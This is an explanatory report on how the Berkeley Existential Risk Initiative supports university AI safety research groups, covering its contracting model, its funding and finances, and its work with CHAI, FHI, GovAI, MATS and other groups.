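The university's administrative charge assumes that it keeps 10 percent of the donation. BERI's charge is an estimate from its 2023 accounts, in which management costs were just under 6 percent of program spending, excluding some grant money that BERI returned. The estimate is probably low, because BERI counts some of its core staff's work as program spending. The group would not pay this cost if BERI's other donors covered it.

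BERI's engineer finishes six days before the deadline, and the university's finishes nine days after it. Most of the gap comes from the assumption that the purchasing office takes 10 days. If it took three, the university's engineer would finish on day 32, only two days late. If the engineer also had insurance and had already completed the forms for an earlier job, the work would be done on day 27, in time for the conference. A well-run department with regular contractors might therefore have little need for BERI.

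The university's extra $500 buys insurance that may pay if the engineer accidentally destroys another laboratory's data. In the imagined BERI case, the engineer has no insurance, and BERI and the laboratory might have to argue over who pays.

A regular university hire would take much longer than either contract. UMass Amherst's *Research Fellow* (2026), an advertisement for a full-time post in AI, gave applicants 88 days to apply, from May 7 to August 3. But a university that wanted an engineer for four weeks would have little reason to run such a search. The contract route also varies within one university. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory that the University of California runs for the federal government, has its own policy for hiring consultants (Berkeley Lab, 2026).

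### Where BERI's route fails

BERI can pay people quickly only if they are allowed to work for it. Many doctoral students at US universities are on student visas, which usually let them work part-time on campus but require special permission to work for an outside employer. A researcher on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, may work only for the employer that petitioned for it, so BERI would have to file its own petition. BERI could instead hire someone who stays in another country and works remotely, but this suits jobs like programming, not a laboratory technician's job, which has to be done in person.

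BERI's staff are visitors on campus, and the department decides who gets a key card, a desk or a network account. The AI standards job and the Princeton job were both remote, so neither needed this access. An event coordinator has to be there in person, and might not be able to get into the building without help from university staff. At CHAI's first workshop, Berkeley's staff cooperated with BERI's coordinator. Gianna Kone, a Berkeley administrator who assisted Russell, praised the arrangement and thought that a regular partner who knew the university's contacts and policies could fill such gaps again.

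Research on people needs the university's approval no matter who pays. Suppose a group wants 200 volunteers to judge whether a chatbot's answers are honest. BERI could pay the volunteers within a day, but the professor generally can't begin until the university's ethics board has reviewed the study or found it exempt. If a BERI engineer will handle the volunteers' names and answers, the board may also have to approve the engineer.

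The same can happen with restricted data. A hospital that shares patient records with a university usually signs an agreement about who may see them and on which computers. An engineer on BERI's payroll is an outsider under such an agreement. The group can ask the hospital and the university's lawyers to add the engineer, but this may take longer than hiring one through the university. The group would do better to have university staff handle the records and to give BERI's engineer artificial data in the same format.

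BERI's support also depends on a person's membership in the group. In BERI's January 2022 survey, one user complained of losing the support after leaving an organization and having to move the work elsewhere. BERI had agreed to help the group, and its donors had often given money for that group alone. A researcher who leaves can therefore lose the university post and BERI's help at the same time, while contractors are still mid-job.

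## Who chose the groups and who paid for the support

BERI's first university partners came through personal contacts, such as Critch's at CHAI and Tallinn's at CSER. This was a reasonable way to start for a charity with almost no staff, because its leaders could judge people they already knew. But researchers who had not met anyone at BERI had no obvious way to ask for help.

### From personal contacts to open applications

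In May 2020, BERI began inviting any university-affiliated group or individual researcher to apply for its free services. It repeated the call in April 2021, giving applicants about two months to respond, and Bernath issued another in May 2022, giving them about six weeks.

These calls mainly required applicants to have a link to a university and to work on "longtermist" projects, meaning projects intended to improve the very long-run future. Both large teams and single academics could apply. Bernath wrote in early 2022 that most of BERI's collaborations were on AI research.

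In July 2023 BERI advertised instead for "trial collaborators", whose collaborations would last for a limited time and might then become permanent. BERI dropped the word "longtermist" from the new call and asked for academics whose research fit its mission. This condition is close in meaning to the old one, since BERI's mission is to improve civilization's long-term prospects, but an engineer or a biologist can meet it without accepting a label that comes from the effective altruism movement.

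Trials let BERI take more risks on people it did not know, as it already did with contractors. If a new group turns out to need little help, or its work has little to do with existential risk, BERI can let the trial lapse rather than end a standing arrangement. Open Philanthropy funded an expansion of the program, recommending $70,000 in October 2023 so that BERI could admit more applicants for 2024.

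BERI describes its partners in more demanding terms in its 2024 tax return than it did in the calls. In the copy at Siviq, BERI says that it takes legal and ethical responsibility for projects that its research collaborators judge important for reducing existential risk. It describes these collaborators as people who have made that goal both their main career ambition and their main intellectual focus. Few academics would fit that description. BERI probably does not apply it strictly to newcomers, because it also says in the return that the trial program serves "a wider variety" of research groups.

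BERI advertised its open calls for applications on the EA Forum, so a professor who had never heard of effective altruism would probably have heard of them only through a colleague. Bernath argued on the same forum in September 2022 that effective altruism relied too much on personal connections.

### How fast the program grew

In January 2022, BERI had 14 university collaborations. Two years later, it reported working with 37 university groups and said it had taken on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year. Its full-time core staff grew from one person to two in 2023, which meant about 18 groups per person.

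The value of the support rose too. BERI had provided more than $1 million of help by May 2020, $2 million by April 2021, $4 million by May 2022 and $6 million by July 2023, according to its own running totals. BERI took about three years to provide the first million and about one year to provide the second.

Later counts are not comparable with the earlier ones, because they combine university groups with projects outside universities. In 2026 BERI's home page said in one place that it had supported more than 150 groups and projects since 2017, and in another that it had supported more than 115. Cooper, however, gave 115 as the number of collaborations active in 2026. BERI has clearly grown since January 2024, but the counts don't separate out how many of the additions were university research groups.

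BERI's work also grew more slowly than the number of groups, because most of the new groups were small. In 2024 BERI spent $3.73 million on its main collaborations and only $196,602 on the trial ones. The main program served groups at Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, UMass Amherst, Stanford and Princeton. Another dozen trial groups would hardly have changed BERI's budget, though each would have brought new people with new requests.

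### General support and money for one group

Donors give BERI either general support or restricted gifts. General support can pay for anything that serves BERI's mission, including its own staff's salaries, its accountants and services for a group that has no donor. A restricted gift pays for one purpose, usually one collaboration.

Some gifts fall between the two. Open Philanthropy's $70,000 was for the collaboration program as a whole, so BERI could choose which applicants benefited. The sum equaled about a third of what BERI spent on trial collaborations in 2024. Open Philanthropy had earlier given $150,000 in general support, which it hoped would help BERI establish new collaborations.

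BERI decides which groups may use its services, but donors largely decide how much each group can spend. At the end of 2024, BERI held $3.42 million in donor-restricted funds and $891,498 in unrestricted funds. A group with a donor's backing can therefore hire engineers for a year, while one backed only by BERI may get a software subscription and some help with travel.

### The 2017 budget

BERI's first large budget shows the two kinds of cost side by side. In its 2017 proposal, BERI estimated that its core operations would cost $162,490 over 18 months. This would pay for a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a writer on contract. The contractors for CHAI would cost another $241,400. The total was the $403,890 that Open Philanthropy granted:

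$162,490 + $241,400 = $403,890

BERI already had access to about $50,000. Of this, $30,000 was in the bank, donors had promised nearly $15,000, and the other $5,000 was a loan due that year. Its planned core team would have cost roughly $9,000 a month, so the money would have lasted five or six months if BERI hired no contractors for CHAI.

Core operations made up 40 percent of the budget. This figure measures something different from the share of a private gift that a university keeps (for example, 10 percent), so comparing the two doesn't show which is more expensive.

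Part of the difference comes from how the percentages are calculated. Universities often state their indirect-cost rate as a percentage of direct research spending, not of the whole grant. At a rate of 60 percent, a laboratory that spends $100,000 on research needs a grant of $160,000, of which overhead is 37.5 percent. By the universities' method, BERI's core cost came to 67 percent of the CHAI budget.

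That comparison would still be unfair to BERI, because its core staff were supposed to do much of the work that CHAI wanted by finding contractors, setting up their pay and overseeing the arrangements. At a university, some of this work falls to a department administrator or to the researchers themselves, whose hours are not billed as overhead. BERI's core staff also had to set up a new charity and develop projects with FHI and others, so other groups stood to benefit as well as CHAI.

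The comparison is also unfair to universities because BERI, unlike Berkeley, did not have to provide buildings, libraries or laboratories. CHAI's researchers kept using Berkeley's offices while BERI's contractors helped them, so a donor who funded CHAI's work through BERI relied on facilities that somebody else was paying for.

BERI's core cost was also mostly fixed, so its 40 percent share mainly reflected BERI's small size in 2017 and would fall as BERI did more. The proposal included an optional $245,810 for further contractors, with no increase in the core budget. If Open Philanthropy had funded that too, the core share would have dropped to 25 percent.

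### Donors who used both routes

The grant list of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) shows which grants to a group went through its university and which went through BERI. The amounts below are recommendations to donors, grouped by the year of the round. They combine gifts from Tallinn, Jed McCaleb (who made a fortune in cryptocurrency), Moskovitz (who joined in 2026) and some other funds.

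| Group | Through BERI | Through the university or its charity |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, Berkeley | $498,000 (2021), $168,000 (2022), $631,000 (2023) | $779,000 (2020), $898,000 for Critch's work there (2021) |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Berkeley | $522,000 (2023), $141,000 (2025), $57,000 (2026) | – |
| FHI, Oxford | $495,000 (2021), $270,000 for its AI governance team (2021) | $248,000 for its Research Scholars Programme (2020) |
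| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | $347,000 (2021) | $125,000 (2020) |
| Existential Risk Laboratory, Chicago | $329,000 (2026) | $380,000 (2023) |
| Autonomous Learning Laboratory, UMass Amherst | $150,000 (2022) | – |
| DMIP (full name not listed) | $66,000 (2024) | – |
| CSER, Cambridge | $20,000 (2020), $37,000 (2021) | $90,000 (2019), $145,000 (2021) |
| Safe Robotics Laboratory, Princeton | $52,000 (2023) | – |

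The recommendations through BERI total about $3.8 million. CHAI accounts for a third of this, and together with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which is also at Berkeley, it accounts for more than half.

CSER is the clearest case of a donor using both routes at once. In the first half of 2021, SFF recommended that Tallinn give it $145,000 through Cambridge in America, the university's US charity, and $37,000 through BERI. The likely reason for the split is that CSER needed the university to employ its researchers and wanted BERI for purchases and contractors. The list doesn't show whether this is right, because it describes both grants as general support.

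SFF recommended $779,000 for CHAI through the UC Berkeley Foundation in late 2020, and $498,000 through BERI a year later, with Tallinn and McCaleb each giving about half. CHAI's needs may have changed in between. The Stanford and Chicago groups also received money first through their universities and later through BERI.

Open Philanthropy has also funded university groups both directly and through BERI. In February 2024 it recommended $713,000 to BERI for work on AI standards and on frameworks for managing AI risks, and a separate grant to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for related work. According to Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago*, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants in 2025, totaling $380,800, for the Existential Risk Laboratory's summer research fellowship. About $245,000 was for the university, which leaves about $136,000 for BERI. Open Philanthropy also paid for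 engineers at CHAI through BERI.

Donors still fund most university groups without BERI. In SFF's main 2024 round, the grants recommended for Tallinn to fund included about $1.7 million for seven groups through their own universities, such as laboratories at Brown and the Australian National University. Only one university collaboration, DMIP, was to receive money through BERI, a grant of $66,000. Some of the seven groups may never have considered BERI, but their universities were evidently able to accept a grant from Tallinn.

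Critch has ties to SFF, BERI and CHAI. But SFF's recommendations come from a regularly changing group of independent assessors, so he does not simply direct the money to his own projects. The $898,000 for his own work went through Berkeley's foundation rather than BERI, whose board he chaired. That was the better choice, since BERI would otherwise have had to approve its own chair's spending.

### Income and spending

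BERI's tax returns cover both its university support and its grantmaking for Jaan Tallinn, so the early totals are a poor measure of university support alone. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from Siviq's copy of the 2023 return, which also shows the totals for other years.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8.28 | 0.67 | 7.61 |
| 2018 | 1.67 | 3.84 | 5.44 |
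| 2019 | 0.86 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| 2020 | 1.95 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| 2021 | 2.80 | 2.45 | 2.37 |
| 2022 | 6.86 | 3.43 | 5.80 |
| 2023 | 7.27 | 6.95 | 6.12 |
| 2024 | 5.76 | 7.57 | 4.31 |

BERI's large income in 2017 and its spending over the next two years largely reflect money that Tallinn gave it to grant to others. Income was lowest in 2020, after that grantmaking had ended, and more than tripled over the next two years.

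Some of the later growth came from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers that BERI housed, rather than from university groups. In 2023 BERI spent $3.72 million on MATS, or 60 percent of its program spending, which left about $2.5 million for everything else. In 2024 it spent $3.22 million on MATS and $3.93 million on the main and trial collaborations together. The collaborations figure probably includes some projects outside universities, because the return has no separate heading for them.

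BERI's net assets fell in 2024, but the unrestricted money it needs to keep itself running rose by $194,343. The fall came from restricted funds, which dropped by $2 million, partly because BERI paid $1.52 million to MATS's own charity.

BERI names a donor only with explicit permission and combines all other donations into one line for each year. The EA Forum's entry on BERI gives totals up to July 2022: more than $7 million from Tallinn (including money he gave for other organizations), more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, and more than $1.6 million through SFF.

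Tax filings by BERI's funders cover later years, but they often name an intermediary rather than the original donor. Grantable, a site that compiles these filings, lists $19.6 million in grants to BERI between 2020 and 2024, about four-fifths of BERI's income in that period. Two-thirds of the grant money came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That foundation hosts donor-advised funds, including SFF's, so people outside the foundation chose where much of its money went. Founders Pledge gave $3.2 million and the National Philanthropic Trust gave $2 million.

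These intermediaries also make BERI's support look broader than it is. To count as a public charity, BERI generally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, and it reported 88 percent in 2024. The test limits how much of one person's giving counts as public support, but it usually counts a grant from another public charity in full. A rich donor's gift through a community foundation can therefore count in full. BERI appears to depend on a handful of people and grantmakers, and it spent $4,176 on fundraising in 2024.

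Outside accountants have checked most of these figures. They audited the accounts for 2020 to 2023 and, according to the 2024 return, those for 2024. For 2019 BERI had only a review, in which an accountant asks questions and looks for implausible figures but does much less testing than in an audit. BERI's transparency page, last updated in July 2025, also links to accounts for 2017 but to none for 2018, when BERI was still distributing Tallinn's money.

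### Returning the FTX money

BERI also lost some income it had already received. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its founders had financed the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had given BERI $100,000 by July of that year. On the day of the filing, Bernath asked on the EA Forum when recipients of such grants should return them voluntarily.

A bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes reclaim payments it made before it collapsed, even from a charity that accepted the money in good faith. This is called a clawback. In February 2024, BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. It shared the outcome because many forum readers might face the same claims.

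BERI's 2023 tax return records $389,745 as "return of grant funds" without naming the donor. If this was all FTX money, BERI must have received more than the $100,000 known in July 2022. The repayment equaled more than half of the unrestricted money BERI held at the start of the year. But those reserves fell by only $27,516 during 2023, so the repayment did not leave BERI short of money for its own operations.

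### What the core staff cost and what they do

BERI reported $413,157 in management costs for 2024, less than 6 percent of its program spending. That is far below the 40 percent core share of 2017, but the 2024 figure leaves out the core staff's work that BERI counts as program spending. Program spending also includes $2.5 million that BERI passed on as grants, and paying a grant takes much less work than employing an engineer. Without those grants, management costs are about 9 percent of program spending.

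Donors have often preferred funding a particular group to paying for BERI's administrative work. SFF recommended $247,000 in general support for BERI in late 2020, but no more until late 2023, when it recommended $60,000. It recommended $126,000 in 2024 and nothing in 2025. In 2026 it recommended $221,000 from Tallinn and $328,000 from Moskovitz. Together, these two grants exceed the total of SFF's earlier recommendations for BERI's general support, and are about $136,000 more than BERI's reported management costs in 2024.

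The money pays for a very small team. In *BERI is Hiring*, Cooper wrote that her successor as deputy director would be BERI's second core hire in five years. BERI had 36 employees at some point in 2024, but most of them worked for the groups and projects it supported. It also sent out 81 tax forms reporting payments to contractors and others not on the payroll. The two people in charge, Bernath and Cooper, together earned about $290,000, including benefits.

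BERI tracks its staff's hours closely, and in 2024 Cooper added up hers for the previous 12 months. She spent 35 percent of her time directly supporting the university groups, 23 percent on general management, including almost daily meetings with Bernath, and 15 percent on finance, such as budgeting and preparing for the annual audit. External communications took 8 percent, partly because even a short blog post went through three or four rounds of editing. Professional development took 5 percent, and the remaining 14 percent went to personnel matters, fundraising, travel and special projects.

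In a 40-hour week, 35 percent is 14 hours, or about 23 minutes for each of the 37 groups that BERI had in January 2024 if divided evenly. Bernath also helped the groups, and the hours were surely uneven, since a group that is hiring needs far more help than one that wants a monitor. Still, most groups must have asked for very little in a typical week, which may explain why BERI could add small ones with little extra staff time.

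About half of BERI's work had known deadlines, such as board meetings and monthly accounts. Much of the rest was answering new requests. Over two weeks Cooper logged 80 tasks, which took from one minute to two and a half hours each. She had a background in finance and did more of the accounting than BERI had planned. She expected that a successor without that background might spend as little as 5 percent of their time on accounting. Somebody else would then have to prepare the accounts, and the only other member of the core staff was the executive director.

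## What BERI did for CHAI, FHI, CSER and later university groups

CHAI received more help from BERI than any other university group did. BERI began by finding CHAI an event coordinator in 2017, and about five years later was setting up a computing cluster for the center with a grant of more than $1 million. FHI and its AI governance team also relied on BERI for people and money. BERI did much less for CSER. The groups that joined later ranged from individual professors with small grants to a Stanford initiative whose training program became larger than the rest of BERI's work.

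### CHAI's workshop and website

CHAI held its first annual workshop on Friday and Saturday, May 5 and 6, 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Berkeley's staff could not cover the event on short notice, so BERI, which was about three months old, hired Roxanne Heston to coordinate it. Gianna Kone, the Berkeley administrator, told BERI that Heston "was able to be there when nobody else could be".

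Kone's comment is good evidence that the university had nobody else to send, but weaker evidence that the workshop needed BERI. CHAI's researchers could have signed in the guests and dealt with the caterers themselves, though they would have missed some of the workshop.

Smitha Milli, who was about to start a doctorate at Berkeley, had built and maintained CHAI's website. When BERI's web developer took over, she or a colleague could email him requests, and he needed almost no supervision. She said she could now give more attention to AI and AI safety. Her other work included *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a paper on when a robot should follow a person's orders, which she and three colleagues posted on May 28, three weeks after the workshop.

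BERI can't take credit for that paper, but it shows how valuable a student's time was to CHAI. The developer also did the job faster than Milli had, so CHAI gained both Milli's time and quicker work. BERI collected both testimonials for a grant proposal, which was unlikely to include unhappy users.

CHAI needed this kind of help partly because it had almost no staff. It hired an assistant director, Rosie Campbell, in October 2017. By September 2020 it had five staff, nine faculty investigators and around 30 graduate students and postdocs (Russell 2020, *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*). By then Open Philanthropy's grants to BERI for CHAI were mainly for engineers and other researchers.

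### Engineers for CHAI

CHAI's central idea is that a machine should try to help people get what they want while staying unsure what that is. It has to learn their preferences from what they do, and its uncertainty gives it a reason to let them switch it off. CHAI's researchers study this mathematically as an "assistance game" between a person and a machine. Much of the work is theory, and someone has to write a lot of code to test whether the algorithms work in practice.

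In 2017 BERI wanted to hire engineers to help CHAI build a virtual assistant, which could have brought some of these ideas to real users. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its later grants mention engineers and computers for CHAI but no virtual assistant. Russell wrote in 2020 that CHAI was still in the first phase of turning its approach into a practical framework.

Open Philanthropy was the main funder of BERI's engineering work for CHAI. It made five grants to BERI that were wholly or mostly for the center:

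| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | Contractors for CHAI and BERI's core staff |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 over two years | One year of machine learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI |
| Probably February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster and a part-time administrator for it |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 over two years | Stipends, software and computing for interns |

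The total is just under $3 million, including the money for BERI's core operations in the first grant.

Open Philanthropy briefly explained that it made the January 2019 grant because conversations with professors and students had led it to believe CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. It did not publish an estimate of how much more, or name a project that was held up by the lack of an engineer. Most researchers would accept an engineer at no charge, so their enthusiasm alone is weak evidence that the money would do more good there than elsewhere. But the judgment was at least informed, because Daniel Dewey, who investigated the grant, had been one of FHI's first technical AI safety researchers.

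The grant allowed BERI to hire the engineers temporarily or permanently, which suited its habit of trying people out first. BERI paid one of its engineers a base salary of about $171,000 in 2023. At that rate, $250,000 would cover one person for almost a year and a half, not counting benefits and payroll taxes, so CHAI was getting one or two engineers.

The November 2019 grant was much larger, at $705,000, but only part of it was for hiring. Open Philanthropy described it as one year of support for researchers hired by BERI and two years of support for CHAI, and did not publish the split. The full amount therefore overstates the spending on engineers for CHAI.

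### Who the engineers were and what they built

Steven Wang and Cody Wild probably held two of these jobs. In September 2021, CHAI (2021) called both research engineers and congratulated Wang on starting a master's degree in computer science at ETH Zurich and Wild on joining Google Research. Their job title and the timing fit the positions that Open Philanthropy had paid BERI to fill, but CHAI did not name their employer, so one or both may have been on Berkeley's payroll.

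BERI had predicted in 2017 that such jobs would appeal to people who wanted to work in industry, where finished software counts for more than papers. Wild's move to Google fits that prediction, but Wang returned to university.

Wang also co-wrote the software that best matches what BERI wanted its engineers to do. *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque et al., 2022) presents a free library of algorithms that learn from people. Three learn to copy demonstrations of a task, three use demonstrations to infer the demonstrator's goal, and a seventh learns from people's choices between examples of behavior. Researchers can compare a new method with these algorithms without rebuilding them all. Rebuilding them can easily take weeks and introduce errors.

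BERI's 2017 job description for a machine learning engineer listed publishing CHAI's software, reproducing existing results in a usable form and measuring how well algorithms perform. The library does all three. Gleave and colleagues checked its algorithms against earlier published results and wrote automated tests that cover 98 percent of the code. Academics often skip testing because a paper can be accepted without it. CHAI's students had good reason to move on to the next paper once their code produced a result, because CHAI aimed most of its papers at the most selective AI conferences.

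Still, BERI can claim only part of the credit for the library. It has ten authors, and six of them were affiliated with FAR AI, the research nonprofit whose board now includes Bernath. Several were doctoral students at Berkeley, and Russell was one of the ten, so some academics evidently did find time for careful software.

Wang and Wild also helped organize the 2021 BASALT competition, in which teams trained AI systems to do loosely defined tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as making a waterfall and photographing it. No formula can score such tasks, so human judges compared the results. The competition addressed CHAI's main concern, which is how to get a machine to do what people want when nobody can specify it exactly.

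### A cluster and interns for CHAI

Open Philanthropy's next grant recommendation for CHAI was $1,126,160 for BERI to help create an in-house computing cluster, buy computing resources and hire a part-time system administrator. The grant description is undated, but Open Philanthropy's following grant for CHAI came after "February 2022 support", which was most likely this grant.

BERI was set up to fill posts like that of a part-time administrator. CHAI needed someone to keep the machines running but did not have enough work for a full-time post. The cluster probably also accounts for much of the equipment that BERI owned at the end of 2023. If so, a charity with two full-time core staff owned much of the hardware that a leading AI safety center used for its experiments.

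With the last of the five grants, Open Philanthropy funded stipends, software and computing time for CHAI's interns. Internships suit BERI because interns stay for a few months and many have no other tie to Berkeley. But universities routinely pay interns, so this work was far from the gaps BERI had filled in 2017. BERI was now handling a regular part of CHAI's program, perhaps because it was already CHAI's usual channel for Open Philanthropy's money.

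### FHI's first projects and research help

In 2017 BERI was developing a few small projects with FHI but did not describe them in its proposal. Sandberg includes a photograph of FHI's AI governance team, from around its launch in 2017, that shows Heston, BERI's coordinator at the CHAI workshop. BERI hoped to build a pool of people who could move between groups, and she looks like an early example, although FHI may have recruited her without BERI's help.

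FHI already had able administrators, but they were overworked. Bostrom recalled that one of them, Tanya Singh, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks at a time, and that Carrick Flynn, who had a Yale law degree, volunteered for the lowest-level office tasks. BERI could take on some of their work.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey that asked machine learning researchers in late 2019 when they expected AI to reach various milestones, including matching humans at nearly every task. Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's AI governance team, was a co-author. The paper acknowledges research support from BERI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and separately thanks four research assistants by name. BERI may have paid one or more of the assistants.

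BERI's help was a small part of a large collaboration. The project had many other backers, including Open Philanthropy, through a grant to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, and the Long-Term Future Fund. The authors still needed a university for the ethics review, and the University of Pennsylvania's board exempted the study.

Such help had limits. FHI's website was part of Oxford's web domain, and Sandberg writes that the institute lost the ability to update it in 2022. BERI could have hired a developer for FHI as easily as for CHAI, but the developer would not have had access to the site.

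### Holding money for GovAI

FHI's AI governance team called itself the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. It studied how governments and companies should handle powerful AI, and in 2020 it had nine core researchers. In May of that year, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for GovAI via BERI. (Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund many of Open Philanthropy's grants.)

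GovAI planned to use the money to bring in two senior researchers and a postdoc as visitors, an average of $150,000 each. Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the judgments of the committee members who reviewed the proposal.

GovAI announced in its annual report that two visiting senior researchers came in 2020, Joslyn Barnhart of the University of California, San Diego, and Robert Trager of UCLA. GovAI did not connect them to the grant, but their number and title closely match those in the grant. They also published a paper with Dafoe that year on whether votes for women make democracies more peaceful. Political science journals are slow to publish, so the three had probably begun it well before the visit.

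This money may have gone through BERI for two reasons. The Faculty of Philosophy's 2020 freeze on FHI made it awkward to send a new grant to Oxford. And if the visitors were Barnhart and Trager, who both already had jobs at American universities, a US charity could pay them or their universities more easily than Oxford could. The second reason would have applied even if FHI had been on good terms with the faculty. SFF also recommended money for GovAI through BERI the next year.

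GovAI left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gives a more specific trigger. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford told the team that he could not also keep his Oxford post, and GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on that post.

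The two accounts are compatible. GovAI had already considered setting up a nonprofit because the administrative overhead would be much lower, and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Dafoe's job forced a decision the team was already half inclined to make. Complaining publicly about the faculty would also have been tactless while several FHI researchers still needed the university's approval to work with GovAI.

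GovAI relaunched under the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity with an office in Oxford, rather than under BERI. Open Philanthropy sent its next grant to the team, $2,537,600 over two years, through the Centre, and GovAI thanked the Centre in its relaunch announcement for acting as its temporary fiscal sponsor. GovAI now needed an organization that could take responsibility for everything it did, including its staff in Britain, while it set up its own legal entity. A charity in the same city was a natural choice. BERI had been useful earlier, when GovAI was still part of a university and only needed a way to receive one grant outside it.

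### CSER

BERI presented CSER as one of its three main partners, alongside CHAI and FHI, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative Mission*, a summary of BERI's description of its purpose from around 2021. Given Tallinn's ties to both BERI and CSER, one might expect BERI to have done a great deal for CSER.

SFF recommended $57,000 for CSER through BERI in 2020 and 2021, compared with $765,000 for FHI and GovAI in 2021 alone. The $57,000 would pay one full-time research assistant for between seven months and a year at the $30 to $50 an hour BERI later offered, or it could cover a good deal of software and travel. It would not pay for a team of engineers or a computing cluster, but CSER had less use for either because its researchers mostly write about policy and risk.

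Open Philanthropy recommended $140,050 for BERI's collaboration with David Krueger, a machine learning professor then at the University of Cambridge, about two and a half times the $57,000 for CSER. His work needed programmers and computing power, and BERI's experience at CHAI was directly useful for that.

### Stanford's fellowships and MATS

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a group of Stanford faculty and students who work on threats to civilization. It ran a summer program in which students did research under a mentor. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $210,000 to BERI for the students' stipends.

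This work differed from BERI's work at CHAI. If each student received $7,000, for example, BERI would have had to pay 30 people, collect tax forms from most of them and answer their questions, which are simple tasks but all come at once. Universities can pay their own students fairly easily but often find it harder to pay outsiders, so a program open to students from elsewhere has more reason to use a charity.

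Open Philanthropy renewed its support in June 2022 with $400,000, almost twice as much as before, according to Longterm Wiki. Tallinn also gave to the collaboration through SFF. The renewal shows that the funder was satisfied enough to continue, but it is little evidence of what the students achieved or whether they would have entered the field without a stipend.

SERI's largest legacy at BERI was its second program, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (now MATS), which it started in the winter of 2021–22. New researchers in the program spend a few months on AI safety projects with an experienced mentor. BERI provided the program's legal home. MATS moved its in-person work to Berkeley and soon became much bigger than the summer fellowships.

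By 2023 MATS accounted for most of BERI's program spending, and by 2024 it had its own charity. It probably split off because of its size. With a budget of more than $3 million a year, MATS could afford its own accountant and personnel staff, and it could also choose its own board. While it stayed at BERI, BERI's directors were legally responsible for a program they did not design and whose mistakes could have forced BERI to close.

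When MATS separated from BERI, BERI lost a large part of its turnover but much less of its usefulness to universities, because MATS was by then a university project only in its origins. Unlike GovAI, which used BERI briefly and then found another sponsor, MATS stayed with BERI through most of its early growth and left when it could run itself.

### AI standards with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity

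BERI's work with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity is unusual because a BERI employee led some of the research. The center, part of UC Berkeley, studies future problems in digital security. Tony Barrett, BERI's senior policy analyst, worked with the center's staff on standards for companies that develop powerful AI systems.

Congress had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, which NIST published in January 2023. The framework had to suit everything from a bank's loan software to a chatbot, so it was general and left room for more detailed advice on the most capable systems.

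In July 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 to BERI for this work and made a separate grant to the center for related work. It split its 2024 support for the project the same way, so each institution could pay its own people. BERI could hire Barrett's part-time assistants quickly, and the center could publish the results under Berkeley's name, which probably counts for more with a federal agency than a small charity's.

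Barrett and three co-authors published *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* in 2022. In November 2023 the center released a much longer document by Barrett and several colleagues, a "profile" that explains how each part of NIST's framework should apply to developers of general-purpose AI models. Its guidance includes looking for dangerous abilities before release and setting limits on the risks developers will accept.

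BERI's spending is much more directly linked to the result here than at CHAI, where the engineers were among many contributors. BERI paid the lead author, who produced what the grants were for. It's harder to know whether the profile changed how any company behaves, because both the framework and the profile are voluntary and the big AI developers were writing their own safety policies in the same years.

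### Single professors and small laboratories

Most of the later collaborations were smaller than these. Open Philanthropy recommended grants to BERI of $59,400 for Anca Dragan's InterACT Laboratory at Berkeley and $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT. The MIT grant comes to $10,000 a year, enough for 200 hours of a research assistant's time at $50 an hour, or for a few conference trips and some computing.

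Even a small sum can matter to a new professor. Hadfield-Menell had just finished his doctorate at CHAI when CHAI announced his appointment at MIT in 2021. He had to recruit students and set up a laboratory while teaching, and BERI, which he already knew from Berkeley, could handle some of the purchasing.

Several of BERI's new partners came from groups it had already served. Dragan and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote the first CHAI paper on assistance games. Jaime Fernández Fisac, whose Princeton laboratory BERI also supports, wrote papers with them at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended $35,000 through BERI for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Robert Trager, who helps lead the initiative, was a visitor at GovAI in 2020. The initiative belongs to the university's interdisciplinary Oxford Martin School, which had given FHI its first funding. BERI was again supporting AI governance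 research at Oxford, this time outside the Faculty of Philosophy.

Researchers who know BERI keep using it when they move to new universities. This saves BERI the effort of finding and vetting strangers, and partly explains how the program spread to so many universities with so few staff. It also means that much of the growth stayed within a fairly small network of researchers.

BERI's open calls for applications appear to have reached some people outside the field's usual centers, including at Teesside University in the northeast of England. The university's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund* records a project on the existential risks of AI that ran from January 13 to December 17, 2021. The project started eight months after BERI first invited any university researcher to apply, so the applicant may well have answered that call. It was marked as finished after eleven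 months, while BERI's work for CHAI went on for years.

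## Fiscal sponsorship of projects outside universities

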